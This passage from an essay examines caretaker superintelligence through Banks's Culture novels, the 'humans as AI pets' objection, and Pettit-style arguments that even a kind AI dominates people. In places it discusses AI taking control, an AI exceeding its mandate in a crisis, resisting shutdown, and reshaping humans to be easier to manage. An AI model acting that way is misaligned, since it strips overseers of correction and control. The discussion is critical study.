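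Jacobs borrows the phrase "ambiguous utopia" from the cover of an Ursula Le Guin novel. He notices that Banks abolished scarcity but keeps writing about things people can't have. In *Look to Windward*, everyone can experience a concert in perfect virtual reality, yet people are so desperate for real seats that they more or less reinvent money, trading tickets for favors, inviting people they can't stand to dinner, and even agreeing to go camping with them. The composer, a Chelgrian named Ziller, scorns people who remove every danger from their lives and then find life so hollow that they have to invent new dangers.

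Jacobs also asks why Minds that can run a world of thirty billion people keep misjudging foreigners. He suggests that their power is largely "the power of control". They are good at predicting people who speak the Minds' language and use their drugs. The Minds invented the Culture's language, Marain, and Banks told Roberts that it encourages its speakers to think rationally and even humanely. If Jacobs is right, the Minds care for people well partly because they have had thousands of years to shape a population that is easy to manage.

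Academic critics have struggled to name this political system. Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, lists more than twenty names that others have used, from "critical utopia" to "meta-empire", and prefers the internet slogan in her title. Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, describes a civilization based on anarchist principles in which intelligent machines largely manage the community's affairs. Norman considers calling it a minimal state, but notes that the Minds provide health care, defense, education and total surveillance. In his view, people overlook this state because its technology is everywhere. Boucher and McAvan call the Culture "post-political" and worry that it makes rule by superintelligence look normal. These critics largely agree about what the Minds do and mostly argue over whether it amounts to governing.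 I think it does, because the Minds do nearly everything a government does and nobody can vote them out of existence.

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Boris the Brave, gives the most hostile reading. He reads novels against their authors' intentions as a hobby. He finds the Culture's people suspiciously alike. Anyone there could raise an army of clones and teach them the same beliefs, but apparently nobody does, so he infers that the Minds must be preventing it, probably through genetics or propaganda. The Minds destroy any Mind that goes rogue, which he takes to mean that the founding Minds' values have become permanent. He also thinks Special Circumstances is a sham, because Minds could make artificial agents that would do the work better than any human. He concludes that the humans are "closer to pets" than to independent agents.

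Some of this is unfair, since people with long, pleasant lives might not want to raise a clone army. His point about Special Circumstances is harder to dismiss. Banks says in his essay that people need Contact's good works to feel "vicariously useful". If the Minds give humans jobs mainly to make them feel useful, that is kind, but the Minds might want to hide the reason from them.

### What a novel can show

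Banks thought through parts of life under a caretaker that proposals tend to leave out. Nobody would predict the cable car dispute, for example, from Goertzel's seven rules. In *Use of Weapons*, a man who studies alien religions also likes to clean tables, because his research is never finished, whereas "when you clean a table you clean a table." Readers can ask whether a life like his would be enough for them, and may learn something about what they value. Yudkowsky's complaint that the Minds take the main role from the humans is one such reaction.

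The novels are a biased sample of life in the Culture, however. Jacobs points out that stories about nice people who have everything they want are hard to tell, so Banks mostly writes about Contact, where the conflict is. A reader who knew only the plots would overestimate how exciting the Culture is, and probably how badly it behaves.

Banks cannot show that the Minds' benevolence would last, because as their author he decided that it would. In his fictional galaxy, AIs without their makers' values leave. But by Omohundro's reasoning, an AI that wanted to get better at achieving its goals would have a reason to stay and use the galaxy's resources. Banks argues in his essay that any self-respecting AI would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself. That may be true of an AI that likes to be entertained, but engineers would have to give it that preference.

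Banks also decided what the Culture's people are like. Jacobs quotes him telling *Wired* in 1996 that humanity might never become the Culture, because the Culture's people are "just too nice". He told Roberts that humans would probably have to change their own genes first. A real AI as kind as a Mind would be looking after people much more violent and jealous than Banks's characters, and sarcastic articles and the occasional slap-drone might not be enough to restrain them.

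The dystopian reading has the same weakness. Boris the Brave deliberately ignores the possibility that Banks left something out of the Culture because the stories didn't need it. But Banks never wrote a reason why nobody there raises an army of clones, so there is no hidden explanation.

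## The objection that people would become pets or zoo animals

Banks described the passengers on a Culture ship as close to pets, and critics of a caretaker AI often make the same comparison. It is partly right, because a caretaker AI would make people dependent and have the final say over them, as an owner does with a dog. But it would not have to own people, confine them or keep them for its own enjoyment, so it matters which of these features the critics object to.

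### From Minsky to Wozniak

The best-known version of the comparison is Marvin Minsky's remark about intelligent computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," quoted in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970). Darrach had asked Minsky and other researchers what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people. They expected governments to let computers run more and more of the economy and the armed forces. Minsky said that nobody could then safely switch the computers off, because that would be like cutting off a country's food supply, and the Russians were only about three years behind. He warned that people who lost control might never get it back.

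Minsky meant this as a warning. Nobody in the article wants to build a machine that would keep people as pets, and becoming pets is the best that could happen after an accident. But Darrach also reports that researchers at Minsky's laboratory thought a machine more intelligent than people would badly shake people's sense of their own worth, even if it did no harm.

By 2007 the idea was familiar enough to appear in a headline. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reported on a conference about the Singularity, where the gloomier alternative to people becoming pets was an AI that turned the whole Earth into computing material.

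Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, sounded pleased about people becoming pets. In June 2015 he told a technology conference that the thought of AIs in charge had once scared him, but it would turn out "really good for humans" (Snyder 2015, *Apple's co-founder*). He thought that in hundreds of years robots would be clever enough to know they had to preserve nature, including people, and would also help people for having been the "gods originally". ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* quotes him as saying, "We want to be the family pet". He had started feeding his own dog filet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others". Elon Musk used the same image as a warning, telling the scientist Neil deGrasse Tyson that superintelligent robots would treat people like "pet Labradors".

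Only one of Wozniak's reasons, that he feeds his own dog steak, has anything to do with pets. A robot that wanted to preserve nature could do it with a wildlife park and a few thousand humans. He also said that clever robots would realize they need us, but people need cattle and still slaughter them.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes a principle called "recurprocity", under which an AI might treat people well in the hope that its own, more intelligent successor will treat it well in turn. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle but admits that there is no empirical evidence for it. It wouldn't apply to Tegmark's gatekeeper, which has no successor because it stops anyone from building another superintelligence. It could apply to Goertzel's nanny, which would expect a successor within 200 years. Van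 Belle has low confidence that an AI would favor humanity for having created it.

Wozniak may have become less optimistic since then. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists him and Hinton among the first people to sign a call to prohibit superintelligence.

Some recent writers worry more about gradual domestication than about a takeover. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that domestication is far more likely than extinction, because differences in intelligence elsewhere lead to submission and parasitism rather than annihilation. This is too optimistic about how people have treated less intelligent animals, since they have domesticated a few dozen species and exterminated hundreds.

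### What makes something a pet

A pet dog depends on its owner for food and medicine. It is property, so the owner can sell it and, in many countries, have a vet kill it even if it is healthy. It has no say in where the family lives. The owner usually has it neutered or chooses its mate, and keeps it mainly because dogs are nice to have around.

A zoo giraffe lives in an enclosure where the public can look at it, and its keepers manage the giraffe population as well as the individual animal. Those two aims can conflict. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe named Marius because his genes were already common in the European breeding program.

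A caretaker AI would have to reproduce two of these features. People would depend on it, at least for protection, and they would not have the final say, because an AI that people could always overrule would not be a caretaker. The AI could limit the dependence by insisting that people keep running their own farms and hospitals. Unlike a dog owner, it could also let them decide nearly everything else.

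Pet owners can sell their pets, but an AI could have enormous power over people without any right to sell them. A benevolent caretaker would also look after people for their own sake, while a pet's welfare has to compete with whatever else the owner wants. HuffPost UK's *Are We Destined to Be the House Pets of the Robot Revolutionaries?* tells of a girl named Claire who was fond of one of her father's sheep, Peg Leg. Her father killed it and served it for dinner, and he told her only years later. The story is a good warning about relying on affection, but Claire didn't decide what happened to the sheep, whereas a caretaker AI would both care about people and have the power to decide what happens to them.

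A caretaker would find it hard to avoid controlling human breeding. Goertzel's nanny, for example, has to abolish involuntary death. If nobody died and every couple had three children at about thirty, each generation would be one and a half times as large as the last. After a thousand years, the newest generation would be more than half a million times as large as the first. The caretaker would eventually have to limit births, find people somewhere else to live or allow some deaths. Human governments have limited births too, so this alone would not make people pets, but people under those governments could hope for a change of government.

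A caretaker could let people travel wherever they liked on Earth, but it might be less willing to let them leave. A colony near another star could build a rival AI long before the caretaker found out, so a caretaker that had to prevent rivals would either go with the colonists or keep them at home, confined to a very large enclosure.

### Tegmark's dictator, god and zookeeper

Three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios show that these features can occur separately. Conn describes the zookeeper as an omnipotent AI that keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark suggests the AI might keep them for much the same reason people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. He adds that people design zoos to please the visitors more than the pandas.

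The table compares this AI with the benevolent dictator and the protector god. Some of the entries are inferences from Tegmark's descriptions.

| | Benevolent dictator | Protector god | Zookeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people depend on the AI? | Yes | Yes, often without knowing it | Yes |
| Do they have the final say? | No | No, but they feel that they do | No |
| Does it control breeding? | It limits numbers | Not openly | Yes |
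| Does it keep them for its own interest? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it confine them? | No | No | Yes |
| Do they mind? | Most don't | Many doubt that it exists | Yes |

People have no final say in any of the three worlds, but only the zookeeper's captives resemble zoo animals in most other ways. Critics who object to all three worlds must therefore object mainly to losing the final say, which they could do without mentioning animals. If they object only to the zookeeper, they are not objecting to caretakers in general.

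Tegmark nevertheless counts the zookeeper among the friendly AIs that want to coexist with humans, according to Innovation Vista's summary of the book. This is generous, since the zookeeper keeps only some of them. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a forum post arguing against preserving humanity, concedes that there are valid reasons for an AI to keep humans but points out that they don't require keeping nearly as many as are alive now. Curiosity and Wozniak's love of nature are both reasons of this kind. A caretaker AI cares about the people themselves, so it could not treat most of them as expendable.

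Asking people which world they prefer would not show which feature they mind. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents a Future of Life Institute survey that tried something like this to accompany Tegmark's book. It drew 14,866 responses, but the respondents were self-selected and chose between whole scenarios. Someone who rejected the zookeeper scenario might have disliked the captivity, the small population or the misery.

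### Whether it is bad to be a dog

Critics mean the comparison with pets as an insult, but many dogs seem to have excellent lives. Philosophers who write about animals disagree about whether there is anything wrong with keeping pets.

The legal scholar Gary Francione objects to keeping even well-loved pets. He and Anna Charlton live with rescued dogs, but in their 2016 essay *The Case Against Pets* they write that if only two dogs remained, they would not let them breed, even if every puppy were sure of a home as loving as theirs. One of their two main reasons is that pets are property, so the law lets owners put their own interests first. This need not be true of humans under a caretaker AI. The other is that people have bred dogs to depend on them for everything throughout their lives, and the same concern about dependence applies if people lose the ability to look after themselves. Francione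 and Charlton would care for the dogs that exist and stop producing more. Few people would want a caretaker to do the same with humans, so the argument is more useful as a reason not to build the caretaker.

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues in *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012) that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake. People can form a plan for their lives, think it over and change it, so controlling them can wrong them even if they are comfortable. A dog can't do this, so captivity harms it only by making it suffer or keeping it from things it would enjoy.

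If Cochrane is right, a well-kept dog loses nothing by being a pet, but a well-kept person would lose a great deal. The objection then depends on a difference between people and pets, which is that people have plans for their lives and dogs do not. That difference would remain even if a superintelligence were as far above people as people are above dogs, because Cochrane's argument depends on what a creature can do, not on how it compares with its keeper.

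The superintelligence might have some further ability, one people can't imagine, that makes human plans seem as trivial as a dog's choice between two sofas. Its freedom might then matter more than anyone else's. But people would still have their plans, and would lose just as much if it stopped them from pursuing those plans.

A forum comment, *If you’re not supposed to end up as a pet*, argues that being an AI's pet may not go against human values at all. People could not have evolved a specific dislike of it, because there were no AIs to keep them as pets. Any dislike would have to come from a more general one, such as a dislike of being at the mercy of much more powerful humans. That is probably true, but people can still object to being pets for that more general reason, just as they dislike other things that did not exist when humans evolved.

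Cochrane's argument also applies to the protector god, whose people don't know they have a keeper. They can still make and revise plans, so they still have an interest in liberty. They just don't know that something is interfering, much like Harris's traveler, whose passport the government has secretly canceled. Their ignorance spares them the zoo animal's unhappiness, but it doesn't restore their control.

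Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject both pet ownership and Francione's remedy. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that people owe domesticated animals citizenship, having brought them into human society and bred them to depend on it. Citizenship includes a right to live in that society, a share in the public good and some influence over the rules. Animals would exercise that influence with help from people who know them well enough to interpret what they want.

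A caretaker AI could do the same for people with much less guesswork, since people can say what they want. This would clearly be better than being a pet, and it shows that a dependent creature need not be a pet. But the AI could revoke a person's citizenship, just as human voters could revoke a dog's. Sparrow's argument that even a kind owner is a master therefore applies to citizens as well as pets.

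### The Shepherd Test

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test" of whether an AI has begun to treat weaker beings as people treat animals. The name refers to a shepherd, who looks after a flock, protects it from predators and sometimes kills a sheep. Researchers would run the test in simulations or among simpler machines. In one example, a household robot is rewarded only for keeping a home clean, orderly, efficient and safe. It shares the home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that malfunctions and a simulated pet that sometimes wants to recharge. No rule tells the main robot how to treat the others, so it might help them, restrict them or keep the pet away from its charger. The researchers could then ask it to justify its actions.

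The formal version scores an AI from 0 to 1 on four measures:

- *I*, how far it uses weaker agents for its own goals
- *C*, how far it controls their actions
- *K*, how much care it gives them without getting anything directly useful in return
- *P*, how highly it ranks its own survival

The AI passes if every score reaches a threshold. The thresholds for *I*, *C* and *P* are well above 0.5, and the threshold for *K* lies between two limits that Bouneffouf and colleagues do not specify. They call this "bounded care", but the formula sets a minimum for care and no maximum.

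The formula conflicts with the purpose Bouneffouf and colleagues give for the test. They write in their introduction that an AI that passes would recognize the ethical risks of "domesticating" humans and avoid doing so. But an AI that avoided using or controlling people would score low on *I* and *C*, and would fail. A devoted caretaker that controlled people heavily but never used them for anything might score 0.9 for *C*, 1 for *K* and 0 for *I*, and would also fail, because it exploits nobody. A farmer who was fond of his sheep and sold them for meat would probably pass. The formula also omits an AI's ability to justify its behavior, which they describe as crucial.

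It makes more sense to treat a pass as a warning. Bouneffouf and colleagues partly do this, since they describe the tested abilities as a potentially dangerous threshold. The separate scores would be more useful than the overall result, because a high *C* with a low *I* would at least distinguish a caretaker from a farmer. But none of the scores would show whether the AI was changing the beings in its care to make them easier to control.

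### Domestication

Cochrane argues that keeping people is wrong because they can make and revise plans for their lives. An uncomfortable consequence is that a keeper could make keeping them acceptable by changing them so that they lose this ability.

Selective breeding can change an animal's temperament quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes, allowing only the tamest to reproduce. By the tenth generation, about 18 percent of the pups were eager for human company and whimpered to attract attention. Ten human generations take roughly 300 years, not much longer than the term of Goertzel's nanny, and an AI that could edit genes would not need to wait that long. *Are we the Wolves now?*, another forum post, asks whether people whom an AI had bred for its own goals could question their situation, or whether it would have bred them to accept it.

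Domestication can begin without force. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a public lecture, Jones (2026) describes wolves that lingered near campfires for warmth and scraps, and whose descendants became dogs. He thinks some of today's technology is like those campfires, such as sensors that watch older people at home and call for help if they fall. His team at Swansea University worked with older people to design an alternative that showed them the data about their own homes as heatmaps, physical objects and stories. This is a good example of care that leaves the person in charge, though it is easier to arrange when the machine is not a superintelligence.

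Jones calls his general remedy "human re-wilding", or restoring people's capacity to choose, even when they choose inefficiently. He also asks his audience which animal's life they would pick. A cat, for example, accepts food and shelter but can refuse company and go out all night. Its life sounds better than a dog's, but it can go out only as long as its owner allows it.

*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. Even people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could. Similarly, an AI would have other preferences besides preserving people, and together these might lead it to create a version of humanity that it found more agreeable.

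*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the same website, points out that farmers have bred some chickens to have breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. The farmers wanted meat, so this is a warning about an AI that has a use for people. The treatment of dogs is more relevant to a caretaker because people are fond of dogs. People preferred dogs to the wolves they came from, and by common estimates there are now thousands of dogs for every wolf. Many dogs are healthy and happy, but people who loved pugs bred them to have flat faces, which often make it hard for them to breathe.

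A caretaker AI, unlike one that merely liked having humans around, would not alter people to suit its own tastes, as breeders did when they gave some dogs flat faces. It would make only changes that were good for the people concerned, and it might make none without permission. But suppose it lets parents choose changes to their children. The first generation removes the gene for Huntington's disease, the next removes severe depression, and a later one removes the restlessness that makes people miserable when they have nothing important to decide. Each change makes the children happier, and all the parents agree to it freely. Eventually nobody objects to having a caretaker or understands why anyone ever did.

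It is hard to identify anyone who has lost something, since the last generation never had the restlessness and would be horrified by an offer to restore it. But their contentment is poor evidence that the arrangement is good, because the caretaker helped to produce it. Consulting what they would want after long reflection, as CEV does, might not help either, because the people reflecting would already have been altered.

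The caretaker could refuse to offer people any change that mainly made them easier to look after. This would be a good sign that it did not think of them as pets. But it would also have to leave some people unhappy when it could have cured them, and justify this to their parents by saying that unhappiness was a reasonable response to living with a caretaker.

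## The objection that a kind ruler still dominates

The philosopher Philip Pettit, writing about husbands, employers and governments, explains why losing the final say might matter even under a ruler who is never unkind. Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to AI and concludes that a friendly superintelligence would make slaves of everyone.

### The kindly master

A slave in ancient Rome could have an easy life if his master let him run a shop and choose his own friends. Romans still did not count him as free, because he did these things only with his master's permission. Pettit (2026) draws on this view in *Domination and Subordination*, where he holds that free people can choose as they wish, whatever anyone else would like them to do. He calls the opposite condition domination, from *dominus*, the Latin for master.

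An agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination requires only the power to interfere more or less at will. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but lets the worker speak at election time. The worker can say anything, but only because the employer allows it.

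In *Republicanism* (1997), which Sparrow quotes, Pettit gives three conditions for domination: the stronger person (1) is able to interfere with someone else, (2) can do it arbitrarily, and (3) has this power over at least some of the choices open to the weaker one.

Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean that a decision is up to whoever makes it, not that it is random or unfair. A landlord who can evict anyone at will has arbitrary power even if he only evicts tenants for good reasons. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A 2012 version, quoted in Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), concerns interference that the person affected does not control. An AI whose design forced it to follow people's interests might pass the 1997 test, but it would fail the 2012 test unless people could control it.

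Even in 1997, though, Pettit thought that power stops being arbitrary when people can effectively contest it. That is why, in his view, the citizens of a democracy are not all slaves, even though their government can tax and imprison them. In the 2026 paper, Pettit lists three powers that the people as a whole must take away from the state: the power to keep citizens from leaving, the power to pick on some of them, and the power to make whatever laws it likes. They do this through a constitution, independent courts, elections and protests. If these work, a woman who learns that the state will build a prison behind her house has good reason to blame tough luck rather than hostile officials.

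*Digital Domination* (2025) argues for applying this theory to AI. It describes this kind of freedom as both more and less than an absence of interference. A slave whose kind master never interferes still lacks this freedom, while a taxpayer can have it even though taxation is a form of interference.

Pettit seeks this protection for basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs, rather than for every trivial choice. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. This "eyeball test" depends on whether people have such a reason, whatever they feel, so a timid citizen may pass it and a defiant slave fails it.

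### One choice and four attitudes

Next year, Leila could teach at the village school, sail alone across the Pacific or work on her uncle's farm. She wants to teach. A caretaker AI can close off any of these options at any time, and nobody can stop it. The AI has the same power in every row of the table below, and only its attitude changes.

| The AI's attitude | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
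| It dislikes the idea of her teaching and closes the school job to her | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| It is happy for her to teach, but thinks sailing is too dangerous and disables her boat | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| It was going to disable the boat, but she flattered it for a month and it gave in | Free | Free | Unfree |
| It wants her to decide for herself and has no intention of interfering | Free | Free | Unfree |

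The columns follow a comparison in Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is unfree only if something prevents a person from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin thought that every option had to be open, including those the person does not want. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close them.

Berlin argued against Hobbes that if you are free whenever the option you prefer is open, a prisoner can free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit uses a similar argument against Berlin, and it applies to the third row. If Leila is free once the AI gives in, she has freed herself by flattery, but we don't consider slaves free when flattery gets them what they want from their masters.

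The philosopher Jonah Goldwater defends Berlin's side by arguing that the cases Pettit describes as unfreedom without interference do contain interference. This is plausible for the third row, where Leila could sail only after a month of flattery, which is a different and worse option than simply sailing. But it is hard to find any interference in the fourth row, where she flatters nobody and every option is open to her. A follower of Berlin has to call her free there, and most people who want a caretaker would too.

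Pettit's own example of the fourth row is Nora, in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. As a Prospect review of one of Pettit's books retells it, her husband Torvald has tremendous power over her but denies her nothing. Pettit expects readers to agree that she is not free, and many will. But Torvald turns on her in the last act, when he discovers that she once forged a signature, so some of the unease people feel about Nora may come from doubt about his kindness. It is less clear what they would think about a husband whose kindness could never fail, who would more closely resemble a benevolent caretaker.

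Giving people more control over the AI would change the last column, though making the AI kinder never does. Suppose Leila could appeal to a court of human judges whose rulings the AI could not evade, under a law that she and everyone else had a fair say in. Pettit could then count her as free even if the judges agreed that solo voyages were too dangerous and her boat stayed in the harbor.

### Sparrow's argument

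Luck sets out Sparrow's case as a series of numbered premises, which come to roughly this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

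The second and third premises come from Pettit's theory. The fourth rests on the usual assumption that nobody could restrain a superintelligence. Sparrow's opponents share that assumption, so they can hardly say that humanity would keep a friendly superintelligence under control. Luck attacks the first premise, even though it sounds too obvious to need a defense.

One of three replies Sparrow considers is that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's interests. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used for people's good is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. An old woman who keeps drinking from her family's poisoned spring, for example, cannot resist an AI that seals it, even if the AI is right about her health.

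Another reply is that the AI could ask people what they want and then carry it out, acting as the executive while they act as the legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he says that power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could continue even if it failed to convince them.

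Citizens can sometimes overthrow a modern government that has tanks, because the government needs soldiers to drive them, and soldiers may refuse to attack a crowd that includes their relatives. An AI caretaker with its own robots would not need anyone's cooperation, so people would lack this check on its power even if it consulted them as often as a government does.

The last reply is that engineers might guarantee that the AI would never want to act against humanity. Sparrow admits that this pushes his theory to its limits, but answers that people would still be subject to the AI's whims, since it could "eat" them if it wanted to. To preserve freedom, the AI would have to be *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build this, or that a machine with such limits would count as a real agent. Fixing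 its motives would also make any mistake in them permanent.

These answers don't fit together very well. Sparrow first says that an AI that never wants to harm people still dominates them, but then says that an AI that is unable to want to harm people might not dominate them. The argument depends heavily on that difference.

Sparrow also applies the eyeball test, though an AI has only security cameras for people to look into. He expects people to pander to it as dogs do to their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react. This describes life under a moody superior well, but it fits a devoted caretaker less well, because people would soon notice that pandering made no difference. If they could be certain of its kindness, they might have no good reason to fear it, and the eyeball test would then give a different result from the three conditions. Pettit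 could reply that they would still have reason to defer, because the AI gets its way whenever they disagree.

### The comparison with God

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. How bad it would be matters to anyone deciding whether to build one. On Sparrow's view, research that might lead to superintelligence is like boarding a plane when the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives after a few traumatic days. People board ordinary flights despite the risk of a fatal crash because a safe landing is likely, but they would refuse to board this one whatever the odds.

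Luck's main argument puts God in the AI's place. The philosopher Richard Swinburne defines God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and argues that such a being must also be perfectly good. Even if God had never intervened in anything, God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow's argument works, people should not want God to exist either. Luck expects anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does, to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

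Luck also points out that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he had described. Pettit seems to have worried that human officials are corruptible. A machine might make an excellent official, but this does not mean he would want one that nobody could dismiss.

An atheist can readily accept Luck's conclusion. Believers can also avoid the difficulty if they think that whoever created them has a right to rule them. Christians who prayed in Latin thought so, and for centuries they called God *Dominus* ("master") without objecting to his rule. An AI could not claim that right over people, because people would have created it. The comparison is therefore a problem mainly for believers who think that nobody could ever be a rightful master.

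### Two futures and "optimal freedom"

Luck next describes two possible futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to invent technologies that gradually make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

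The second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while something can still interfere when interfering is right. The AI would leave some wrongs uncorrected. Luck thinks it should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child slightly too harshly.

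This is a strong argument for letting something overrule humanity, but not for a full caretaker. The aliens are third parties, and hardly anyone thinks freedom includes a right to exterminate others. The example gives the AI no reason to stop people from harming themselves. Luck also leaves out a third future, in which nobody builds a superintelligence. People would then presumably lack the weapons to conquer the galaxy, so the aliens would not need an AI to protect them.

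Luck takes a more ordinary example of acceptable domination from a 2021 paper by the philosopher Anca Gheaus. Parents can interfere in almost everything a small child does, and they can often do it badly without anyone finding out. Ending that power would take something like an inspector in every home, and Gheaus argues that removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She therefore accepts that parents dominate their children, but wants the least dominating arrangement that still allows good care.

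Luck says that adults are not like children in the relevant way, and uses the example of parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. The example does show this, but parents have their power because of what children need, and children outgrow that need. Her standard would also be quite hard for a caretaker to meet, because the caretaker's defenders would have to show that nothing less powerful could look after people well enough.

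Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. People who did not understand the AI could not tell whether it had stopped an atrocity or only claimed to have done so. Understanding usually makes a machine safer, but one possible reason it would be a problem here is that anyone who understood the AI well enough to determine what it counted as a good reason to interfere would gain enormous power over everyone else.

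Luck could grant most of this rejoinder. Luck claims only that losing freedom would be acceptable under the right kind of agent, and is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be one. The rejoinder is a good reason not to build the AI, but someone who assumes that the AI is the right kind of agent has already set that reason aside.

### Whether an AI that cannot want to do harm has the power to

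Sparrow remarks that the AI could eat people if it wanted to, but this may be true without showing that the AI can eat people. Suppose a man's phobia of snakes is so severe that he cannot bring himself to want to touch one. He would pick up a snake if he wanted to, but it seems odd to say that he can. Sparrow also doubts whether a machine unable to want such things would be an agent, but this doubt is not very strong either. Luck points out that a person who is unable to want to torture a child for fun is still an agent.

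Pettit does not discuss this case in the 2026 paper, but two of his remarks there suggest opposite answers. He says that someone who has the means to interfere but doesn't know it lacks the power to interfere. If ignorance can take away a power, perhaps an inability to want something can too. But he also says that a power over you is a reason for concern in itself, however unlikely the other agent is to use it. It is unclear whether this applies to an AI for which turning hostile would be impossible rather than unlikely.

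Whether an AI that cannot turn unkind still dominates people probably depends on why it cannot. If the AI could rewrite its own motives but does not want to, it is like Hinton's mothers, who would refuse to have their instincts switched off, and people still depend on what it wants. If its makers can rewrite its motives, the makers dominate people. If nobody can, the AI starts to resemble a law of nature such as gravity, which Pettit does not think dominates anyone. Yudkowsky hoped people would experience the background rules set by CEV roughly as laws of nature.

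This might clear an AI that could never *interfere* with people, but Sparrow and Luck are mostly discussing one that could never *harm* them or act against their interests. An AI that cannot want to harm anyone can still seal an old woman's spring because it believes, perhaps correctly, that this is good for her. It decides when to step in, and she cannot stop it. To escape Pettit's charge, it would have to be unable to overrule people except in ways they controlled, so it would no longer be a caretaker.

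### Contesting something nobody can follow

Perhaps people could get that control through a constitution. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence with one limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and must reauthorize it at regular intervals. Rost assumes it at least tries to do the job, and judges the arrangement by six conditions that a governing institution should meet.

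A superintelligent caretaker would have structural problems meeting four requirements. Better design might keep its mandate from growing and avoid a single point of failure, but Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, need new political theory. People usually reform a dominating institution by, say, narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Such reforms do not help when the domination comes from the gap in ability between the AI and humans. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they can roughly follow what it is doing. If they could not follow the AI's reasons, they would also struggle to judge its performance and contest its decisions, so safeguards that normally back each other up would fail together.

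Rost also describes how the limited job would grow. Legislatures would notice how well the AI did it and hand over other jobs, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis the AI might exceed its mandate, and people would forgive it afterward because its actions had worked.

Understanding may matter less than Rost suggests. A patient can dismiss a surgeon without knowing any anatomy, and a beginner can unplug a chess computer that beats him every time, as long as the plug works. Rost answers that a formal right to override the AI is worthless if people cannot use it in practice. That is true, but the answer again assumes that a superintelligence could always stop people from shutting it down. A more serious problem is that people who could not judge the AI's work would not know when to shut it down. They might do so when it was preventing a war and leave it running when it was starting one, so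 their power over the AI would give them little control.

### What freedom is worth

Sparrow and Luck are closer than their papers' titles suggest, because both treat freedom as something that people may trade. Sparrow does not deny that people should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, as long as they see the prospect as a threat and not a promise, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. Luck agrees that people would lose freedom and thinks the loss could be worth it under the right agent.

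Sparrow's argument has a gap. His first premise is that people should want to be free, but his conclusion requires that they should want freedom more than anything a caretaker could give them, which might include an end to war and to most diseases. He does not try to show this, and it would be hard to tell a mother whose child had a fatal illness that only the caretaker could cure. Critics could object without putting freedom above everything, by arguing that most of the benefits are available without a master, since a cure for cancer does not require anyone to give up the final say.

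A caretaker would also give some people freedom. Pettit wants people protected from domination by other citizens as well as by the state, and a caretaker could protect everyone from violent husbands, bullying employers and warlords. A woman whose husband beats her while the police do nothing might gain a lot of freedom, even on Pettit's terms, by exchanging him for a distant and gentle master, while a citizen of a decent democracy would mostly lose it. But one caretaker would have to serve them both, and its power would cover every basic liberty and might never end, so someone who shares Pettit's values would want to try better policing first.

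### Unfreedom or inferiority

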